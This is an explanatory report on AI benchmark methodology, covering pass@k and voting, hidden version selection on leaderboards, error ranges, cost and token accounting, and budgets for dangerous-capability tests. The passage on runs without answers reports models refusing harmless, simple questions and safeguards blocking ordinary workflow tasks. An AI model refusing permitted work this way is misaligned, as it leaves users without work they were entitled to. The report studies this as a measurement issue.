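C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 21 of them include only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%.

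A much stricter score requires all *k* attempts to be right. Its symbol, pass^k, is easy to misread as pass@k:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

In the example, pass^2 is 3/45, or about 7%, and pass^5 is zero because only three attempts succeeded.

Evaluators can also reduce the five attempts to a single answer. The score from a majority vote depends partly on how often the wrong answers agree. With ties settled at random, the right answer would win a vote of five only 8% of the time if all seven wrong attempts gave the same answer, but 58% of the time if they gave seven different answers. In best-of-k, a second model or a grader picks one of the answers. A grader with the answer key finds a right answer whenever there is one, so the best-of-k score then equals pass@k.

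| Scheme | Score in the example | Could a user without the answer key do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 30% | Yes |
| At least one of five right (pass@5) | 92% | Only with a reliable check, such as a test suite |
| All five right (pass^5) | 0% | Yes, by relying on every answer |
| Majority vote of five | 8 to 58% | Yes, if matching answers are easy to recognise |
| Best of five, picked by a model | 0 to 92%, depending on the model | Yes, with the same selecting model |
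| Best of five, picked with the answer key | 92% | No |

Pass@k measures what a model can produce, which may be much more than a user can get from it. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed number of tokens among ten runs instead of one, the largest gain was on HealthBench, where the success rate rose from 50.1% to 78.4%. HealthBench graders use criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation, but a patient with ten different answers to a medical question would not have those criteria.

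### Credit for a second answer

Resubmission within a single run raises the same problem. McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's first submission with its best. Resubmitting added between 6.4 points (FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (Humanity's Last Exam), averaged over runs with and without feedback on correctness.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain, without and with feedback |
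|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 and 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 and 5 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 and 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 and 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 and 13 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam.

Even the gains without feedback depend on the answer key, because a model earned credit if any of its submissions was right. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks. The researchers report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models settled on right answers and kept them, but this can only be true of the last submission, since counting the first would remove the whole gain from resubmitting. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks.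 A user could copy that method, so it would give a fairer headline figure than crediting any right answer. Evaluators should state which rule they use, the limit on submissions, and what feedback the harness gave the model after each one.

### Requiring every answer to be right

Someone who lets a model work unattended needs it to succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% on the study's main score, which is the chance that 16 answers, four to each variant in a family, are all right.

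Most of the drop comes from the variants. When the top five models answered the same question four times, all four answers were right 94 to 98% of the time. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries.

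The choice of scoring scheme can also determine whether extra test-time compute appears to help. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its chance of getting at least one of the 16 answers right stayed at 100%, but its single-try score rose from 90.9% to 95.6% and its chance of getting all 16 right rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. A report that gave only the first score would suggest that the extra effort made no difference.

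Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their test panel had failed, so the 86% is not an error rate for everyday questions. Individual human raters, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they were not given the variants or asked the same question twice, so the 86% does not show that people are more reliable either.

### When voting changed the ranking

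The scoring method can decide which of two models appears better. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, gives an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects. The report describes a method that samples 32 lines of reasoning and takes the majority answer if enough of them agree. Otherwise, it uses the model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most probable next token. With this method, Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.3%. With one greedy answer each, GPT-4 was slightly ahead, at 84.2% to 84.0%. Google used other questions to set the required level of agreement for each model, which is a legitimate way to tune for the best score, and the report gives both pairs of scores. But a reader who saw only the first pair would think Gemini had a clear lead, without knowing how much that lead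 depended on the voting method.

In February 2025 xAI compared models that had made different numbers of attempts. It reported that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, which scored 86.6%. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025), the Grok score was a majority vote over 64 attempts, and an OpenAI employee objected to the comparison. On a single attempt Grok 3 scored 77.3%, behind the 82% of xAI's smaller Grok 3 mini. Voting reversed that order, as Grok 3 mini rose only to 90.8%.

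Launch tables in 2026 label attempts better, but not always for every model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, in one attempt and 99.2% within four. It gave both figures for GPT-5.6 Sol too (55.9% and 68.7%), so readers can compare the models at the same number of attempts. In June, R&D World (2026) compiled a table from Anthropic's and OpenAI's launch documents. On BrowseComp, a web-research test, the table lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 88.0% with a single agent and 93.3% with several agents working together. It lists only one unlabelled score for GPT-5.5, 84.4%, so readers can't tell whether Mythos 5 leads by about 4 points or 9. Averages over repeated runs also need a label. Agentpedia, a secondary source, says Anthropic's SWE-bench Verified scores in that launch were averages over five trials.

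A fair comparison uses the same scheme and the same *k* for every model. If a competitor has published only a single-attempt score, the developer should put its own single-attempt score beside it and list any voted score separately.

### Publishing the best of many versions

Selection can also happen before a score is published. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many versions of a model there privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions privately shortly before it released Llama 4.

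The highest of 27 scores would be too high even if all the versions were identical, as with picking the best of ten equally good settings. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Many of these researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points. If those are 95% ranges, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. The study's simulation is less useful because its reported results seem inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in the summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text.

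Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the two scores were within each other's error ranges. This is true, but picking the highest score takes advantage of such chance differences. Arena also objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on a variance that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique of the simulation, makes the same point. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. That seems plausible, since more votes mean smaller errors. For companies that test more than 10 models in parallel, Arena promised to mark the score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

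New votes correct the published score, but they don't show how the other versions did. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, criticised an earlier Arena statement for failing to address this. Arena rightly says that a benchmark should help companies find their best model, and choosing a version that really is better doesn't distort the results. Readers still need to know how many versions the company tried, particularly on a fixed benchmark, where there are no new votes to correct the error.

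The number of versions tried matters less when the versions are similar, because near-identical versions tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden versions there could be before a published lead is no longer statistically significant. In the cases they illustrate, 27 related versions raise the lead needed for significance as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would. One third-place model's lead on the Open LLM Leaderboard stops being significant if its developer tried three or more versions. But of the 394 leads they checked between neighbouring models there, 391 were too small to be significant even with no hidden versions.

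The top score on a benchmark is inflated even when every model makes only one public entry, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect by repeatedly drawing smaller random sets of a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models on each set and measuring how far the winner's score exceeds its score on the full benchmark. It then scales the result to the full number of tasks. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

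In their snapshot of the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which covered 173 models and 500 tasks, two models tied for first at 79.2%. (Anthropic has since reported scores above 95% for newer models.) The estimated excess was 0.9 points, and 13 models were close enough to share the top tier. The leading score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Beating the record by half a point is therefore weak evidence that a model is better than the previous leader.

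SPEC's repeat-run rule, which takes the median of three runs or the slower of two, limits this kind of selection. If errors are symmetrical, the median is unbiased, while the slower run slightly understates the machine's speed. The rule doesn't stop a tester from repeating the whole procedure and publishing the best set of runs. SPEC has no independent auditor for these benchmarks. It assumes that testers are honest and relies on peer review and on others being able to reproduce the result.

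AI evaluators could adopt the rule for whole-benchmark scores, but not for individual tasks. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, the median of three right-or-wrong results is "right" only 22% of the time. Averaging all the runs avoids this problem. The report should also say how many complete runs of the benchmark the developer did and how many model versions it tested, including any it abandoned or left unpublished.

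### An error range over tasks

Besides the number of tasks and the number of attempts per task, a report needs an error range and the method used to calculate it. A common mistake is to treat repeated answers to one question as if they were answers to different questions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites the rule given by Miller in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which is to average each question's answers first and calculate the error from those averages. With *N* tasks, a score *x*ᵢ for each task averaged over its attempts, and an overall average *x̄*, the standard error is:

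SE = √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (N(N − 1)) )

The 95% range extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives 60%, plus or minus 3 points. The correct range is about 10 points either way, because the extra attempts add no information about how the model does on other tasks. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for these calculations, reports that the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one.

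Extra attempts help when results vary from run to run, but only more tasks reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Tasks that are variants of one another aren't independent, so Kelly and colleagues calculated their error ranges by resampling whole families of related tasks. Their second- and third-placed models scored 86.9% and 85.8% on the 16-answer test, with error ranges of more than 5 points either way, so these scores are little evidence of which model is better.

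To compare two models tested on the same tasks, the evaluator should calculate an uncertainty range from the task-by-task differences in score, as in the test for a plateau. This range is usually narrower than one that treats the two scores as unrelated, because both models tend to score low on the same tasks.

### Runs that end without an answer

Some runs end in a refusal, a timeout or a crash, and the evaluator has to decide how to score them. Kelly and colleagues counted them all as failures and reported how often each kind occurred. Of 5,823 failed answers, 95% were wrong, 3% were refusals, 2% hit the output limit and 0.1% came from errors in the harness. Even these rare failures matter when a metric requires every answer to be right. If one of six tries at a question fails and the rest are right, the chance that four randomly chosen tries are all right falls from 100% to 33%.

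Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time and scored 63.0% on the 16-answer test. Counting its refusals and other unanswered runs as correct would raise its score to 67.4%. If the same were done for every model, only three pairs of adjacent models would swap places in the ranking. Kelly and colleagues argue that a model should not refuse harmless, simple questions, so they counted refusals as failures in the main score. They published both versions, so readers who disagree can use the other one.

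Not all evaluators handle refusals this way. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter *The Batch*, describes independent testers who could either mark a refused task as failed or retry it on a fallback model. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so the score would have been either zero or entirely the fallback model's. Vellum, an AI software company, reports that Fable 5 scored 17.1% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and its successor Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Fable 5 scored zero on every task that triggered its safeguards. Without the number of those tasks, readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better work and how much from triggering safeguards less often.

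McFadyen and colleagues repeated any run in which a single call to the model took more than 90 minutes, so these timeouts don't count in their results. This is reasonable if slow servers caused the delay. But if models take longer on hard tasks, a rerun gives them another chance on the tasks they are most likely to fail. A safer rule is to rerun only failures of the evaluator's own equipment or the provider's service, and to count refusals, exhausted budgets and timeouts that the model caused as failures. The evaluator should write this rule down before looking at any scores, apply it to every model and report how many runs it affected.

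## Counting the compute in tokens, money and time

Every attempt, rerun and unpublished version uses computing power, and evaluators should report how much. They can count it in tokens, money, time or the arithmetic operations the chips perform. The choice of unit can change which of two models appears more efficient. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model, at max effort, used a third as many tokens per coding task as GPT-5.6 Sol but cost about 15% more.

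OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a third of the tokens at 2.5 times the price should have cost about 17% less. Providers also charge different rates for different kinds of tokens, and Astra probably used a larger share of the expensive ones.

### One model in several units

The units can also give conflicting results for a single model. Artificial Analysis ran Astra at five effort levels on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score.

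| Effort level | Score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| high | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

From low to max effort, output tokens rose 5.3-fold and time 6.2-fold, but the cost per task rose only 4.4-fold, from $1.42 to $6.24. The slope of a plot of these results would therefore depend on the unit used for compute.

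Tokens are the easiest unit to record because providers return a count with each response. The count also doesn't change when prices do. But each developer has its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same page might be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,300 for another. A token also takes more computation in a large model than in a small one. Token counts therefore work best for comparing runs of the same model.

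Counting chip operations would solve both problems. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). Evaluators can apply this rule to an open model, although it leaves out some of the work of processing long texts. They can't apply it to most leading models because the developers keep the parameter counts secret, as OpenAI does with Astra.

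Counting in money lets evaluators combine tokens, tools and rented machines in one total, and compare models with people. But a price includes the provider's profit margin, and the provider can change it at any time. Human costs are also hard to define. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. It notes that this fee mostly buys the testers' time. Astra's run at max effort with the Provider Adapter cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize also estimated that the energy a tester's brain uses would cost 0.067 cents per game at electricity prices. Using that figure for the human cost would make Astra look far more expensive by comparison, but evaluators can't hire people at that price.

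Elapsed time is a poor measure of compute, though it matters to anyone waiting for an answer. Ten agents working in parallel for an hour use about as much compute as one agent working for ten hours. Elapsed time also depends on how busy the provider's servers are. Artificial Analysis has published two times per task for Astra at max effort, with the same token count and cost: 19.2 minutes at an output speed of 45 tokens per second, and 22.2 minutes at 39 tokens per second.

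Some published times are simulated. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These times come from what OpenAI calls latency simulations. A report should state whether its times are measured or simulated, and how many agents ran at once.

### What belongs in the count

Whatever the unit, the total is only as good as the list of things the evaluator included. These six are easy to leave out.

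| Item | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Use the provider's count of output tokens, because the visible answer may be a small part of what the model wrote |
| Cached input | List it separately from new input, with its own price |
| Tool calls | Add search fees, rented machines and any other models the tools used |
| Discarded attempts | Include every attempt that the scoring scheme needed, including the losing ones |
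| Judge models | Include a judge that picks the answer during the run; list one that only marks the final answer as a cost of the evaluation |
| Failed runs | Include runs in which the system failed; list reruns after equipment faults separately |

Cached input can be the largest item for agents, because the harness usually sends the whole conversation so far back to the model at every turn. The provider can cache its earlier processing of that text and charge less to reuse it. For Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million new input tokens and $1 per million cached ones. During its run of the Intelligence Index at max effort, Astra read 1.68 billion tokens and wrote 54.3 million. At $50 per million, the output cost about $2,700. The input would have cost $16,800 if none of it was cached and $1,680 if all of it was. The total was therefore between about $4,400 and $19,500, and a reader who knew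 only the output token count could not tell where in that range it fell. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis began to report cached tokens and their effect on cost.

A single "blended" price per token also hides an assumption about the mix of tokens. Artificial Analysis gives Astra a blended price of $7.70 per million tokens, which assumes seven cached tokens and two new input tokens for every output token. To sort models into price classes, the company uses a different blend, three input tokens to one output token, which puts Astra at $20 per million. Neither blend matches the index run, in which Astra used about 31 input tokens for each output token.

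Tool costs can matter as much as token costs. An agent that uses few tokens may still be very expensive to run if it trains fifty small models on rented chips. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, recommends including all costs, such as the cost of running experiments when a model is used to improve code.

People have argued most about how to count discarded attempts. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced new results on ten open problems, found by an internal version of Astra. It said the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. Willison (2026) read this as $2,000 for each problem, although OpenAI's wording suggests a total for all ten. The two readings differ tenfold, so the paper should have stated which it meant. The figure also depends on which model's rates are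 used. By September Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as Sol, so the same tokens would have cost about $5,000 at Astra's own rates, if Sol's price had not changed since August.

Willison also noted that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent money on without solving. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call announcements like this "a numerator without a denominator". eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems, but that the company disclosed neither their number nor their cost.

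The cost of the successful attempts can be a small fraction of what an evaluation costs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, each of which a model has to prove or disprove in a form that a computer can check. A pre-release version of Astra solved two of them, at a cost of $218 and $247, but the whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per problem solved. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which brought the number of solved problems to five and the total cost to over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per problem solved. All 172 attempts at the other 63 problems failed.

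Both ways of counting are useful. Finding that proof again would cost roughly $218, now that somebody knows Astra can solve the problem. A mathematician starting on a list of problems like this one should expect to pay closer to $10,000 per solution. Even the first figure varies a lot by chance, since six successful attempts at one problem cost between $47 and $271.

### Brown's case for plotting score against spending

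In the abstract for *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Brown proposes replacing single scores with curves of performance against test-time compute. Brown argues that performance increasingly depends on how much test-time compute a model uses, so a single number hides what the model can do and how it is changing. In the slides for a Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs* (2026), the horizontal axis can also be time.

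The slides describe how quickly the range of run times has widened. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, worked for seconds and its successor o3 for minutes. The company's model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours, and current harnesses keep models working for days or weeks. A single score was a reasonable summary when every model answered in a few seconds, but it is much less adequate when one model runs for a minute and another for a week.

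Astra's score on the Intelligence Index ranged over 14 points between low and max effort. On an earlier version of the index, it had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol by only 6 points when both ran at max effort. Someone who compared the two models without knowing their effort levels could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

Brown's slides also explain why the choice between compute and time matters. A single line of reasoning must proceed step by step, so waiting time eventually becomes the bottleneck. Running several attempts at once shortens the wait but uses compute less efficiently. A system with many parallel agents will therefore look better when its score is plotted against time than against tokens or cost. A developer who can choose the axis after seeing the results can pick the one that makes the system look better.

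METR's survey of possible measures cites Brown's criticism but accepts it only where the score keeps rising with spending. If the score levels off early, one score at a reasonable budget gives readers nearly all the information they need. A fixed budget can also keep a test hard enough to tell models apart. METR quotes the UK AI Security Institute, which found that without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often on its tasks that it could no longer estimate their time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete).

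Evaluators can also fix a target score and report the cost of reaching it. Buyers may find this figure easier to use, and it suits studies of how fast prices fall. But a model that never reaches the target has no cost to report, and METR notes that new models often achieve scores that would have been nearly impossible for older ones at any price.

The curve itself is also hard to measure, because a model that knows its budget might plan differently for a small budget than for a large one. METR therefore thinks models should ideally be told the budget and the scoring rule, though it acknowledges that nobody knows how large the effect is. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their models a tool that reports the remaining time and tokens. When models can see their budget in this way, each point on the curve needs its own runs.

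A budget of $20 per task can also mean either a $20 limit on each task or a $2,000 limit across 100 tasks, which lets the system spend more on the hard ones. METR points out that these produce different curves. A report should say which kind of limit the evaluator used, especially if a competitor used the other.

### Cost figures on leaderboards

By late 2026 several leaderboards published costs, though in different ways. The ARC Prize leaderboard plots each model's score against its cost per task, with lines joining the effort levels of the same model. This is close to what Brown recommends. ARC Prize's separate list of results has no costs, so anyone who copies a score from there loses the cost.

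ARC Prize's results for Astra also show why one unit isn't enough. Runs with the Provider Adapter cost about half as much in total as runs in the Standard harness, and used about half as many tokens on the cases that both solved. But the adapter runs, including those on the public games, were 3.66 times as fast. Someone who looked only at time would greatly overestimate how much computation the adapter saved.

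Epoch AI limits each problem on its Erdős benchmark to $300 and 72 hours of working time. A dollar limit is easy to understand and fair to buyers, but the amount of work it covers depends on the model's price. At September prices, $300 bought at most 6 million output tokens from Astra or 15 million from GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI halved Astra's price, the same model could score higher next year under the same rule. Readers would need the token counts in the report to see that the model had not improved.

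Artificial Analysis divides the total cost, time and output tokens of its index run by the number of tasks. In September, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 points. Astra cost $3.26 and used 27,000 output tokens per task, while Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 and used 78,000. The company later reported a cost of $6.24 per task for Astra on a newer version of the index, although the price per token was the same. Costs per task, like scores, are therefore comparable only within one version of a benchmark.

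Artificial Analysis also plots Pareto frontiers. A model is on the cost frontier if no other model is both cheaper and at least as good. The company reported that, in early September, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.AI were on the cost frontier, while Astra dominated the frontier for output tokens. Meta and Z.AI could compete on price even though their models used tokens less efficiently.

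The Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists a dollar total next to every accuracy score. Its website, Princeton University's *HAL*, shows two agents that both scored 9.2% on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, although one cost $1.74 and the other $111.11. On a web-browsing test, an agent running GPT-5 scored 42.3% for $171, while one running Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% for $1,577. These two agents used different harnesses, so the models may not account for the whole difference. The results are from 2025, and the site has stopped adding new models. Publishing the costs was not especially expensive, since the first 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 altogether, or under $2 each, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

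Arena has also added costs to its agent leaderboard, and a plot of the cheapest model at each level of performance. The costs come from real user sessions, so they reflect the tasks people give to agents, but nobody else can rerun those tasks to check the figures.

### How the TPC put a price beside performance

Database vendors have published prices with their scores for decades. Fujitsu's *TPC Benchmark C Full Disclosure Report* (1998), for example, gives results for a Fujitsu GP 7000 server on TPC-C, which counts the orders a system processes per minute. The server processed 20,170.63 transactions a minute, at a system price of $110.30 per transaction a minute, and was to be available from 21 January 1999. The TPC's rules required anyone who quoted the speed to give the price and the date as well.

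The price of the whole system over five years was $2,224,842.20, including $607,446.20 for maintenance. Dividing this by the number of transactions per minute gives the $110.30. The report itemises everything, from twenty disk arrays for $756,000 down to fibre-optic cables at $175 each. Someone still had to decide what counted as part of the system. The list includes 2,329 network hubs to connect 16,800 users' PCs, but not the PCs.

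Once vendors were competing on price, they began finding ways to lower the prices they reported. They invented cheap terminals for the test and gave themselves "large systems" discounts of up to 40 to 50%, which Morgan says ordinary customers could rarely get. If Fujitsu had taken 50% off everything, its cost per transaction would have fallen from $110.30 to $55.15 with no change to the machine. According to Fujitsu's report, the TPC did not permit individually negotiated discounts, so vendors evidently found ways to present theirs as standard policy. In 2004 the TPC's members agreed to show the discount on each component and to use the price of a single purchase.

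The TPC's current rules (2023) define "benchmark special pricing", the financial counterpart of a benchmark special, as a price reached by methods or values unlikely to appear in a real purchase agreement. Any customer must be able to buy a single unit at the list price without buying anything else except documented prerequisites. The product must have a use other than running the benchmark. Sales and closeouts don't count, because the price has to stay comparable for as long as the result is current. The default is now the cost over three years. Since 2018 the rules have also allowed pay-as-you-go pricing, which is how most customers buy tokens.

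AI evaluators should calculate cost using the public price on a stated date, even if they paid less. HAL, for example, received free credits from OpenAI and Google, but counting those runs as free would not help other people estimate what they would pay. A discount that every customer gets automatically, such as the one for cached input, should be included in the price and listed separately in the report. If a model has no public price, the evaluator can use another model's price, as OpenAI did in August, and label the result an estimate.

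A developer that tests its own model could still cut the price before launch and raise it a month later. The TPC deals with this by requiring the price and availability of a current result to be kept up to date. An AI report could similarly give the token counts for new input, cached input and output, so that anyone can recalculate the cost when prices change. Brown suggests that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year.

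Unlike the prices in TPC results, token prices reveal little about the hardware used. Fujitsu's customers bought the machine, so its price covered the hardware that did the work, whereas a provider can sell tokens at a loss or at a large profit. The Next Platform's *We Need A Proper AI Inference Benchmark Test* makes this complaint on behalf of companies that want to run models on their own machines. It praises Artificial Analysis for collecting token prices but points out that they don't reveal what an AI system costs to build. MLPerf measures that hardware but publishes neither prices nor power use. For now, token prices fairly reflect what customers pay but don't reliably measure computation.

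### From cost per task to cost per solve

Suppose a model spends $2 on each of 100 tasks and solves 60. The total is $200, or $3.33 per solved task. With $20 per task it solves 75, for a total of $2,000, or $26.67 per solved task. The larger budget costs $1,800 more and solves 15 more tasks, so each additional solved task costs $120, much more than the average.

Whether that is worth paying depends on the value of a solved task. If each is worth $100, the small budget produces $6,000 of value for $200 and the large one produces $7,500 for $2,000, so the small budget is better by $300. If each is worth $200, the large budget is better by $1,200, and the two are equal at $120. METR describes a general version of this calculation, which subtracts the cost from the value at each budget and compares models at the budget where the difference is highest. Someone has to put a price on success, which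 is easy for routine invoices and very hard for a mathematical proof.

The user may also be able to save money by running all 100 tasks at $2 and repeating only the 40 unsolved ones at $20, but this requires a reliable way to recognise failures. If the repeats solve the same 15 tasks as before, the total is $1,000 and each extra solve costs about $53.

Cost per solve can also mislead readers about what retrying would achieve. METR describes a measure called cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt at a problem divided by its chance of success. Suppose two models each cost $2 per attempt and solve 60 of 100 tasks on average. If the first has a 60% chance on every task, a user who keeps retrying will pay an average of $3.33 per solution. If the second always solves the same 60 tasks and never the other 40, a solution costs $2 for each of the 60, and retrying the other 40 never produces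 one. Both models have the same score and the same average cost per solve, so the report needs results for individual tasks to distinguish them.

The best model can also depend on the unit. Suppose three systems each solve 60 of the 100 tasks, and each has a single flat price for all its tokens.

| System | Tokens per task | Price per million tokens | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
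| A, a single large model | 200,000 | $10 | $2.00 | 20 minutes |
| B, a single small model | 800,000 | $2 | $1.60 | 40 minutes |
| C, ten agents in parallel | 1,000,000 | $4 | $4.00 | 6 minutes |

System A uses the fewest tokens, B costs the least and C finishes first. Each developer could truthfully advertise its system as the most efficient. A company that processes insurance claims overnight would probably choose B, while an engineer trying to restore a failed website would pay the extra $2.40 for C.

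## Choosing the budget for a safety evaluation

A company selling an AI system wants it to score high, but a developer testing whether its model is dangerous may prefer a low score. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, a model that could give serious help with a cyberattack needs stronger safeguards. A developer whose model scores below such a threshold can release it sooner and at less expense, and it can get a lower score by stopping the test early. A team that stops early only to save money would also get a score that is too low. Evaluators call the effort to draw out a model's best performance "elicitation", and they say a test with too little of it "under-elicits" the model.

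The hardware rules offer little protection here because SPEC and the TPC wrote them to prevent inflated scores. SPEC makes a tester republish a pre-release result if the finished system is more than 1.75% slower. A safety evaluation needs the opposite rule, one that applies when the released system is more capable than the one tested.

Some practices that work well for scores used to market a model also become misleading in a safety evaluation. Counting refusals and exhausted budgets as failures stops a developer from inflating a coding score, but in a test of cyberattack skills it makes the model look safer. Pass@k can make a medical chatbot look better than it is, but it is a suitable measure of risk from an attacker who needs only one success and can tell when an attack has worked.

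Developers have taken some of this into account. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares their safety documents from that period. Some developers tested a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the safety measures that would make it refuse. One scored cyber tasks by pass@12 and multiple-choice biology questions by the consensus of 32 answers, but often allowed only one attempt at self-improvement tests.

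### Two hours or fourteen

AISI has measured how much the token budget matters in cyber tests. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need, and it timed experts on over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results predicts an 80% chance of success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

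AISI later compared horizons at two budgets.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

Increasing the budget twentyfold made the horizon six or seven times as long. Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with an 80% horizon of at least eight hours. A frontier model would be far below that threshold at the smaller budget and far above it at the larger one.

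Neither frontier figure is precise. In May 2026 the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so the 14-hour estimate probably extrapolates beyond AISI's tasks. The two-hour estimate is odd because Mythos Preview had solved all six long tasks on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. It may reflect failures on shorter tasks, or a trend line fitted through several models.

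A separate study by Lyptus Research supports this. Two models had a 50% time horizon of about three hours with 2 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that the horizon of one of them, GPT-5.3 Codex, rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its failed tasks were rerun with 10 million tokens. Some of that gain may come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget.

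The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. According to The Decoder, the time horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget, compared with every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

Low caps have this effect because they cut off the longest tasks first. AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, and found that the tokens required rose with the time a person would need. Its rough order-of-magnitude estimates are thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These estimates rise faster than the relationship AISI fitted, in which 60 times as much human time requires at most about 60 times as many tokens.

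The Last Ones is a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, every model would have failed, and the evaluation would not have shown which ones could complete the attack with a larger budget.

AISI still uses the 2.5-million cap to track progress because it keeps results comparable over time, though AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. A small budget is sensible for that purpose, but deciding whether a model is safe to release also requires a larger one.

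### Whose budget to copy

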